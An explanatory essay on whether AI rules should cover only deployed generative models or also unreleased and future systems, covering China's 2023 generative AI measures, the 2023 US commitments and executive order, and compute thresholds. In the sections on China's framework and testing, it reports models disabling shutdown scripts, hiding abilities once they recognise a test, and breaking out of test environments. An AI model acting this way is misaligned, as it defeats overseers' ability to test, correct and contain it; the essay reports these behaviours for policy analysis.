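# Whether AI rules should cover only deployed generative models or also future general-purpose systems

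## What a rule's scope is and which AI systems are in dispute

In law, a rule's scope is the set of cases it applies to. Even a strict duty to test for dangerous abilities has no effect on a model outside the rule's scope. Lawmakers began writing rules specifically for artificial intelligence (AI) in the early 2020s, and those rules differ in scope. Some bind a company only once it offers a model to the public. Others apply while the company is still training the model, or while only its own staff use it, and a few bills target systems that nobody has built.

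### What a scope clause settles

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, split scope into four questions: what a rule regulates (material scope), who has to obey it (personal scope), where it applies (territorial scope) and when (temporal scope). For example, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act covered providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems in the Union", wherever the provider was based. The "what" is AI systems, the "who" is providers, the "where" is the European Union (EU), and the "when" is the moment of sale or first use. "When" can also mean the date a law takes effect, but most of the disputes concern the moment in a system's life. The scope trigger is the fact that brings a system or company under a rule, such as that sale or first use.

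Defining which systems a rule covers is usually the hardest part of writing its scope. Schuett (2023), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argued that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" for this purpose, because existing definitions cover too much and some also leave out too much. Almost any definition of AI covers a program that plays board games, which does not need regulating. A definition based on achieving goals would leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, though regulators should worry about such a car. Schuett proposed that lawmakers instead name the source of the risk, which could be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), an application such as facial recognition, or an ability such as acting on the physical world.

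*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what lawmakers outside the United States and China have done. It sorts legal definitions into five types by what brings a system into scope: a written description, a measured threshold, the context of use, formal designation by a public authority, or the kind of content the system produces.

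Some of these routes work only late in a model's life. A company has to know whether a rule covers its model before the first duty falls due, which Schuett and colleagues point out may be before, during or after training. Abilities can appear unexpectedly in training, so if developers had to register in advance every model that *will* be able to write malware, they would have to guess which models those were. Developers plan and pay for training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run) ahead of time, which helps explain why it became the most popular trigger for rules on the most capable models. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order of 2023 used 10²⁶. But compute is only a proxy for ability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Schuett and colleagues therefore describe the threshold as a first filter, followed by a risk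 assessment to determine whether the developer has further duties.

### From training run to product

A hypothetical developer starts training a model in January. Its engineers begin using the model in May, customers get access in September, and by December a hospital software firm has built it into a product. A rule could begin to apply at any of these points, and the later it begins, the longer the model goes uncovered.

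Training has two main parts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, developers first feed the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine the model with narrower sets of examples and with reinforcement learning. A rule can start to apply before training begins, based on the planned compute, or partway through. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argued for a rule that applies partway through, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

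Testing overlaps with the later part of training, since developers alternate between refining a model and checking it. At this stage, a rule can use a capability threshold, which is a level of tested or expected ability at which extra duties begin. Some companies have set such thresholds for themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, reported that the company's model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework, which calls for stronger safeguards. These thresholds depend on reliable tests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

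From May the imaginary model is in internal deployment, doing real work only inside the organisation that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, which is making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also distinguishes internal deployment from development, when engineers are building a tool that is not yet operational. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) think the word "exclusively" leaves out too much, because a model on sale to the public may also be writing training code for its successor. Their definition covers any model that does such privileged work inside a developer, whether or not outsiders can use it too. The exclusive sense is more useful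 for questions of scope, because rules about release can already cover a released model.

A model used inside the company that developed it often has fewer safeguards and more powers than the public version. Kwon and Casper mention versions that comply with any request, and systems with permission to change code or launch training runs. One relevant law, California's SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The start of internal use is hard to identify because use can grow gradually without a launch. An engineer might try the model on a single bug in May, and whole teams might depend on it by July.

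External deployment, in September, is much easier to see. The developer makes the model available to customers or the public through an app, through an interface for other companies' software, or by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Users report problems and outside researchers run their own tests, so a regulator can learn a lot without asking the company. A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, applies its ban on non-compliant deployment at this stage. Kwon and Casper explain that the bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A duty that begins on release comes late for downloadable weights, since nobody can recall them.

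Integration turns a model into a product, which technical writers call a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. The developer may do this before release, and other businesses do it afterwards, as the hospital software firm does in December. A rule that applies at this stage covers the product or its use, and often binds a different company from the one that trained the model. Schwab and colleagues found that in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, most duties apply at this stage, to businesses that buy or deploy AI, and almost no binding duty applies to the model's builder.

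Developers and standards bodies divide this sequence in different ways. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has three stages, with containment during research, close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse after external deployment. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the standard stages so that its advice fits existing regulation. It covers AI agents, which plan and act on their own, and acknowledges that they blur the boundaries between stages and that tests before deployment poorly predict what they do afterwards.

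### Generative, general-purpose, frontier, AGI

These four words sort AI systems by different properties, and laws borrow them as triggers.

A model is *generative* if it produces text, images, audio, video or code, so a program that reads text aloud in a synthetic voice is generative even if it can do nothing else.

*General-purpose* describes breadth. The EU AI Act's definition turns on whether a model can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and whether developers can build it into many products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to a variety of problems. A molecular structure is none of the outputs that make a model generative in the sense above, so a rule written for generative models could miss AlphaFold 3 entirely. (The EU definition,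 which also requires "significant generality", may not stretch that far either.)

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Not all general-purpose models meet that standard. The Canadian company Cohere, for example, trains and releases general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues placed them below SB 53's frontier-model threshold of 10²⁶ operations, based on compute estimates as of July 2026. That threshold is fixed, while the most capable models keep improving. Over time, such a law may cover models that are no longer exceptional, or miss exceptional models that use less compute.

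Artificial general intelligence, or *AGI*, is a level of ability. Schuett and colleagues define it as AI that achieves or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. OpenAI has written of systems "generally smarter than humans", and Google DeepMind of AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. These definitions set different thresholds, and none specifies how the system must be built. AGI might be a larger version of today's generative models or something built quite differently, and in either case a rule about it would need a test of performance. Some scholars doubt that anyone will ever build AGI, while surveys cited by Schuett and colleagues show that many others expect it within years or decades. A rule about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at most or all cognitive tasks, would also need a performance test, and the bills that mention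 superintelligence set different thresholds for it.

### The two positions

One view is that rules should apply to AI systems in use. Regulators should look at what people and companies do with AI and the harm that results, so duties begin when a developer offers a model or a business applies it to a task. On this view, a model that has never left its developer's data centre counts as research. According to Schwab and colleagues, the policy analyst Anton Leicht makes a similar case for countries without a leading AI developer, because governing how companies deploy models is what those countries can realistically do.

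Supporters of a wider scope want duties to begin before release, and many also want rules for systems that have not yet been built. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep their most advanced systems in-house at first, possibly for as long as the systems are in use. Rules that apply only after release would never cover a system kept in-house throughout. Some supporters would extend the rules only to training and internal use, while others would also restrict kinds of system that do not yet exist, especially superintelligence.

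### Two meanings of "future"

Arguments about "future AI" often conflate models that a developer has built but not released with kinds of system that nobody has built, such as AGI. An unreleased model may be an ordinary successor to one already on sale, a few weeks from launch. A rule can cover unreleased models without covering unbuilt kinds of system, or the reverse. A law on internal use applies to current unreleased models and needs no definition of AGI. A law triggered by release would apply to AGI only once somebody released it, and only if the law defined AI broadly enough. A ban on superintelligence would not affect today's unreleased models unless it defined the term loosely enough to include them.

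Unreleased models already have consequences outside the companies that hold them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company had discovered flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on while testing models it had not yet released. That February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had still listed mathematical problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. OpenAI wrote that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing the individual steps.

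AI is also speeding up its own development. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study of public models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's evaluators saw non-public evidence for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing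 it could accelerate other developers.

This brings the two meanings of "future" closer together. In 2025, Stix and colleagues collected company forecasts that put the arrival of AGI between 2026 and 2030. If models now do much of the work of building their successors, the first system of a kind nobody has built yet will quite possibly be an unreleased model that its developer is already using before anyone outside can test it.

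## China's 2023 rules for generative AI offered to the public

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued binding rules for generative AI. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August that year. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They expressly leave out organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Few rules anywhere are so clearly confined to deployed generative models. (In the same month, US companies made voluntary commitments to the White House about models more powerful than any yet released.)

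### The April draft and the July text

The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It approved the final version on 23 May, according to its official Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023).

The draft seemed to cover much more. In the translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, Article 2 covered anyone who researched, developed or used generative AI products, as well as anyone who offered services to the public. On that wording, the rules would have covered a laboratory that trained a model and kept it private.

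Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, call this translation misleading. On their reading, the draft covered people who developed or used a product only if they also served the public with it. The Chinese grammar supports this reading, because a single clause ties both "develop" and "use" to serving the public. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) translates the sentence much as they do. If Sun and Zeng are right, the draft never covered the secretive laboratory, and the change in July was smaller than the common translation suggests.

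The final text dropped the word "develops" and added an express exclusion, so a research institute that doesn't serve the public no longer had to rely on a reading of the draft's grammar to fall outside the rules. PwC also thinks the new wording covers only those who serve the public directly, while the draft also covered indirect providers. That would help a company that builds a model for someone else's app.

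The duties also became lighter. The draft required a security assessment before any public launch. Sun and Zeng report that seven Chinese scholars proposed keeping that requirement only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The final July text does this. The draft had also required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no language model can guarantee, and had given providers three months to retrain a model to stop it repeating unlawful output. The final text calls for "effective measures" to improve accuracy and sets no deadline for retraining.

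### Why the regulators narrowed the rules

Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, attribute the new exclusion to public comments on the draft. They say that leaving out research greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing models, and that leaving out internal use reassured businesses that wanted generative AI to make their staff more efficient. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) similarly argues that organisations were likely to adopt in-house tools widely, and that treating those tools like public chatbots would only hinder their use.

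The CAC, which focuses on controlling online information, issued the April draft alone. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Science and Technology joined it in issuing the final version, which also added the law on scientific and technological progress as a legal basis. The China Project expected the science ministry to act as a counterweight to the CAC.

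The government's question-and-answer text on the Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, repeats the exclusion without defending it. As background, it quotes Xi Jinping's instruction, at a Politburo meeting, to value the development of "general artificial intelligence" (the Chinese phrase is also the usual one for AGI), foster innovation and guard against risks. It then lists problems that generative AI had already caused: false information, violations of personal information rights, threats to data security, and bias.

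Public release is a sensible trigger for most of that list. Sun and Zeng thought the main risk the CAC foresaw was that people would use generative AI to manipulate opinion or stir up unrest, and a chatbot that only its developer's engineers can use poses little of that risk.

### What a covered provider must do

The duties fall mainly on providers, meaning any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer a covered service, including through an application programming interface (API). If the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm under existing rules for recommendation algorithms.

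Once the service is running, the provider is responsible for its output as a producer of online content would be. Output must not incite subversion or separatism, promote terrorism or ethnic hatred, or include material that is obscene or both false and harmful. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. The provider must also label generated images and video, protect users' inputs, take steps to keep minors from becoming dependent on the service, and handle complaints. Inspectors can require it to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

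Some of the duties concern training. Providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have a legal basis for using personal information, and set clear rules for the people who label data. The hypothetical developer that starts training in January becomes a provider only when it opens its model to the public in September, but it is then responsible for data it collected in January, so a careful company would comply from the start. If the developer cancelled the launch and kept the model for its own engineers, these duties would never apply.

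The sanctions also depend on the developer offering a public service. The draft included fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but the final text dropped them, and most of the penalties now come from other laws. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn or publicly criticise a provider, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Suspension does not affect a developer that has no public service. None of the 24 articles mentions tests for hacking ability, help with building weapons, or behaviour that escapes human control.

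*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and SAC, is a more detailed national standard for the same services. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory.

### What falls outside

A developer has no obligations under the Measures when it trains a model of any size or ability, provided it offers no service to the mainland public. The exclusion covers organisations that "use" the technology as well as those that develop it, so internal deployment is outside the rules even when the model is writing code for its successor. A bank that buys a model to summarise its own files is also excluded. The China Project pointed out that foreign suppliers could therefore still sell to Chinese businesses, even if they refused to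 follow China's censorship rules for public chatbots.

Neither the draft nor the final text defines "the public", so the boundary is less clear than the exclusion suggests. Sun and Zeng asked whether the draft covered a service licensed to one company for in-house use, a service open only to certain public institutions, or a model that anyone could download and install. The final text settles the in-house case. PwC still found the wording imprecise, because the exclusion names particular kinds of institution, while the general clause already leaves out any service not offered to the public, whoever provides it.

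The rules are still awkward to apply to downloadable models, which are common in China because its leading developers publish the weights of so many of their models. A developer that publishes a model's weights but runs no service of its own is arguably not a provider, although anyone can then use the model. A business that builds a public chatbot on those weights clearly is a provider, and may have to answer for training data it has never seen.

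China's general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information can still apply to an unreleased model. Ethics review may matter more. A draft translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs would govern the ethics of AI "science and technology activities", and builds on existing review rules for scientific research. An ethics committee could therefore review a project long before release, though this is different from testing the finished model for dangerous abilities.

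### Later guidance on loss of control

Chinese regulators continued to write rules for products. Like the 2023 rules, a later draft on humanlike companion AI applies to systems offered to the public. The legal guide Chambers quotes the draft as covering systems that "engage in emotional interactions with the public".

In September 2024 TC260, a committee that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's most influential AI standards body, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which covers more distant risks. The framework creates no legal duties and is meant to promote consensus and coordination on AI safety among governments, companies, researchers and others. According to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, the framework leaves open the possibility that future AI could obtain outside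 resources on its own, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

TC260 expanded the framework in September 2025, though it was still only guidance. According to AsiaOne, version 2.0 added the possibility of an AI making a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before it began gathering resources and copying itself. The new version also adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which a commentary on the CAC's website explained as protection against threats to human survival. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), written for European standards bodies, notes that version 2.0 introduced principles for grading risks and strengthened its advice for every stage of an AI system's life.

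Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more concrete about loss of control. It cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and of models that hid their abilities once they recognised a test. It also describes models that exploited flaws in a test environment to break out and intrude into real systems. Its preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of progress might exceed what humans can foresee and control.

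Version 3.0 has separate safety guidelines for research and development, deployment, operation and use, including the stages that the Interim Measures leave out. But it also calls for tolerance towards research and makes innovation the first priority. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said that the framework is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow. A company that needs the CAC's goodwill for its public chatbot may therefore have a reason to take the advice seriously for its unreleased models too.

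### The 2026 guidelines on agents

Between the second and third versions, on 8 May 2026, the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued guidelines that define AI agents as systems able to perceive, remember, decide, interact and carry out tasks autonomously, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The agencies were reacting to products already in use. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said phone assistants and similar agents had brought risks including privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour. The official also cited a national target of more than 70 percent adoption for agents and similar applications by 2027.

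The guidelines separate decisions that only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions it may make alone. The user keeps the final say over all three. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses of agents to permit and can apply filing, testing and product recalls. Oversight of agents used for entertainment and office work relies mainly on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

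These guidelines are mostly a work programme and do not bind developers in the way the Interim Measures do. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), they call for tools to discover, block and recover from improper agent behaviour, but set no deadline or penalty. AsiaOne nevertheless says they "require" developers to get better at this. Filing, testing and recalls would become obligations through other laws, regulations and standards. The guidelines also state the principle that safety should extend to research and development, but they set no test that a model must pass before its developer can use it.

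### Binding rules for products, guidance for what may come

China has written its binding AI rules for services that people were already using. The CAC and its partners regulated recommendation algorithms first, then synthetic media, then generative AI. Developers have mostly had non-binding guidance for systems that are still in the laboratory or not yet invented.

There is a good case for regulating public services first. The harms listed in 2023 were already happening, so regulators could match duties to them without guessing what future models would do or defining AGI. Feedback on the draft showed that companies could not meet some of the duties, and regulators corrected several of these within three months. Researchers could train and test models without first persuading an official that the work was safe. This mattered to the government because it wanted Chinese developers to catch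 up with American ones. Duan and colleagues link the Measures' support for research to US restrictions on advanced chips.

The case against regulating only models offered to the public is that a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. A developer could train a model, discover that it can break into well-defended systems, and use it internally, and the Interim Measures would not require any test, report or safeguard. If the model then attacked an outside network, China's general laws could apply, but only after the damage. A public-release trigger works for harms that reach people through a product, which are often small enough individually for a regulator to notice and correct, but it doesn't address an accident inside the developer's own systems.

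How much this matters depends partly on how likely such accidents are. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider loss-of-control scenarios overstated because they assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions. The experts argue that people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, and can shut it down. That argument was easier to accept in May 2026 than in September, when Framework 3.0 described models disabling shutdown scripts and breaking out of isolated test environments. These incidents also weaken the argument for delaying binding rules until harm is observed, because escapes during testing are observed harm, and they happened at a stage the 2023 rules do not cover.

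### Plans for a broader law

A general AI law could close the gap, but the government has wavered on writing one. In June 2023 it announced plans for such a law, and The China Project reported that a first draft was likely in late 2024. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its 2023 and 2024 plans. The 2025 plan omitted it, as the legal scholar Zhang Linghan noted in a commentary quoted by Geopolitechs (2025).

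Interest in a comprehensive AI law revived in 2026. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026) reported that in March the head of the national legislature's standing committee promised more research on AI legislation. In May the State Council put comprehensive AI legislation back on its agenda, this time promising to speed it up. On 4 November, a day after a press conference by the National Development and Reform Commission, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would accelerate "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. China still had no unified national AI law.

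The scope of any such law is still undecided. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) says the cabinet also wants faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and major uses of AI. Rules on uses would probably apply from deployment, as the 2023 Measures do, but rules on computing power could apply much earlier, since a developer needs chips before it has a model to release.

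## US measures of 2023 for models more powerful than any released

China's rules of July 2023 covered services that the public could already use. That same month, the US government obtained promises from seven companies about future models more powerful than any on the market. In October, President Joe Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any developer had officially reported using.

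Anyone writing a rule for models more powerful than any released has to describe them without having seen them. The July text defined them by comparison with existing products, while the October order set a numerical threshold. Both methods became harder to apply within three years, for different reasons.

### The July commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The commitments that refer to specific models cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as released models.

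Five of the eight commitments refer to models or systems "in scope". The companies promised to red-team each major public release, which means attacking the model to find dangerous behaviour before others do. They also promised to protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark generated audio and images, and publish reports on what each new model can and cannot do. The other three, on information sharing, research on social risks and work on problems such as cancer, have no such limit.

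This scope left out every model already released. Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 that week, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted that an uncensored version appeared online within a day. Scharre's colleague Tim Fist pointed out in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the promises also excluded future models only as capable as GPT-4, and apparently specialised systems too. Specialised systems can be dangerous. Researchers had already turned a generative drug-discovery tool into one that proposed thousands of potential chemical weapons. But Fist thought so many organisations could build such systems that getting promises from all of them would be nearly impossible.

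Three of the five limited commitments, including red-teaming, also depended on public release. A company that trained a model more powerful than any released and used it only internally had promised to protect the weights but not to red-team the model. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies also never said how red-team results would affect the decision to release.

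The comparison with the frontier became harder to apply as new models came out, because nobody had specified which date "current" referred to. If it meant July 2023, the commitments would soon cover ordinary products. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of ability. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on it, and GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model OpenAI released later, scored 1.66.

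If "current" instead meant the date of each new release, the commitments would cover only models more powerful than any already released. A company might finish a model in May that outperforms everything available and plan to launch it in September. If a rival released something better in July, the company's promise to red-team would no longer cover its own model, even though that model would be no less dangerous than before.

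On either reading, somebody has to judge which model is more powerful "overall". OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 both scored 2.51 on Ho and colleagues' scale, so neither clearly beat the other. Several Claude models did better on coding tests, and worse on tests with images, than their overall scores predicted. Under a voluntary scheme, a company chose its own tests and could therefore reach different answers depending on which ones it used.

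### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October, using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. The order's reporting rules concerned "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Models met the definition even if the version sold had safeguards.

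Nobody can confidently apply a definition like that before training, because the model's abilities are still unknown. In practice, the measures used interim thresholds for training computation, which applied until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The main threshold was 10²⁶ operations, but it was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

Companies had to give the government three kinds of information on a continuing basis:

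- their current or planned training of such models, and how they were protecting the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they were protecting them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response.

Until the government's standards agency issued guidance on red-teaming, the results had to include any tests the company had run related to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

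The order also required anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under twelve days.

None of these requirements depended on release. The hypothetical developer that starts training in January would have had to report its plans beforehand if the planned run exceeded the threshold. The duty would have continued through internal use in May, and cancelling the September launch would not have ended it. Before September, China's Interim Measures would have required nothing from this developer, and the July commitments would have required very little.

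However, the order only required developers to report information. Officials could not use these provisions to block a training run or make a developer fix a problem. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes that the order did not even require red-team tests, though a company with no results to report would have looked irresponsible. The paper also found that, as of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the main threshold. The order was effectively a way to give officials early notice of the next generation of models.

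President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That was too soon for the order to be much of a test. Trump's own order on frontier models, issued in 2026, is voluntary. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* says companies may offer models for government cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before a planned release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high compute thresholds in later US bills back to the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order, and California and New York both adopted that figure in their laws.

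### Estimating training compute

For a typical language model, a short formula gives a good approximation of training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and parts of words in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction. It then performs about four more per parameter to calculate which changes to the parameters would improve the model's predictions.

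Take a model with one trillion parameters (10¹²), trained on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10¹³):

6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶

This model is just over the order's threshold. An Nvidia A100, an AI chip introduced in 2020, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, by Heim and Koessler's figures. Training the model would therefore take roughly 10,000 of these chips working at full speed for a year.

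In a "mixture of experts" model, only some of the parameters process each token, and the formula counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, training it on the same text would take about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the threshold.

Regulators also have to decide which stages of training to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the large first stage, because the refinement that followed usually took about 1 percent as much compute. The EU AI Act also counts the later stages, which looks like the better choice now that developers rely much more on reinforcement learning after the first stage.

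### Why regulators chose it

A major advantage of training compute as a threshold is that developers plan it in advance. A developer can tell a regulator months ahead that a run will exceed the threshold, and can secure its systems before there is a model to steal.

Heim and Koessler list other advantages. Compute is easy to calculate, and a cloud company can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. It is also hard to game, because a company that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. By contrast, a company can train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability the test was meant to detect.

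Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high compute threshold does not affect universities and small firms. Under Heim and Koessler's optimistic assumptions about chip rental prices, the final training run for a 10²⁶ model cost about $70 million in 2024, compared with $7 million for a 10²⁵ model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that regulators' workload would also be limited, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs and each does so once or twice a year.

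Heim and Koessler also explain why compute is only a rough guide to danger. More compute reduces a model's errors in predicting text by a fairly predictable amount, and fewer errors usually bring greater ability, though particular skills can appear suddenly. How dangerous that ability is depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

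### How a compute threshold decays

When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a fixed compute threshold meant to cover exceptional models would soon cover ordinary ones. Better training methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so models with the abilities that worried regulators can fall below the threshold.

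The improvement in methods was publicly known in 2023. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7 per year. For more recent AI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 3 per year.

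Ho and colleagues put the figure at about 6. They first compared models within the same family, which differ in size but share the same methods, to see how much ability extra compute buys. They then measured how far the best models had improved beyond what their extra compute could explain. In their equation,

ability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

*k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* at 0.168 and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a fixed level of ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The factor was about 9 among the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not those models were the most capable.

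For a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today, these rates have the following effects:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |

The central estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 1 to 50 times a year, mainly because Ho and colleagues had suitable data on only three families of models, all made by Meta. The Llama 3.1 family alone implies a factor of 20, and the two older families imply 4 or 5. They also had to assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs. Still, if the sixfold yearly rate had held since Biden signed the order, a capability that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would have needed only about 4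 × 10²³ by December 2026.

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in ability. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figures include the later stages of training, and many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶.

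The word "most" allows exceptions, and in a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov argued that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Even so, if the order had still been in force with its interim threshold, Anthropic would not have had to report most of its 2026 models, including some of the best in the world when they came out.

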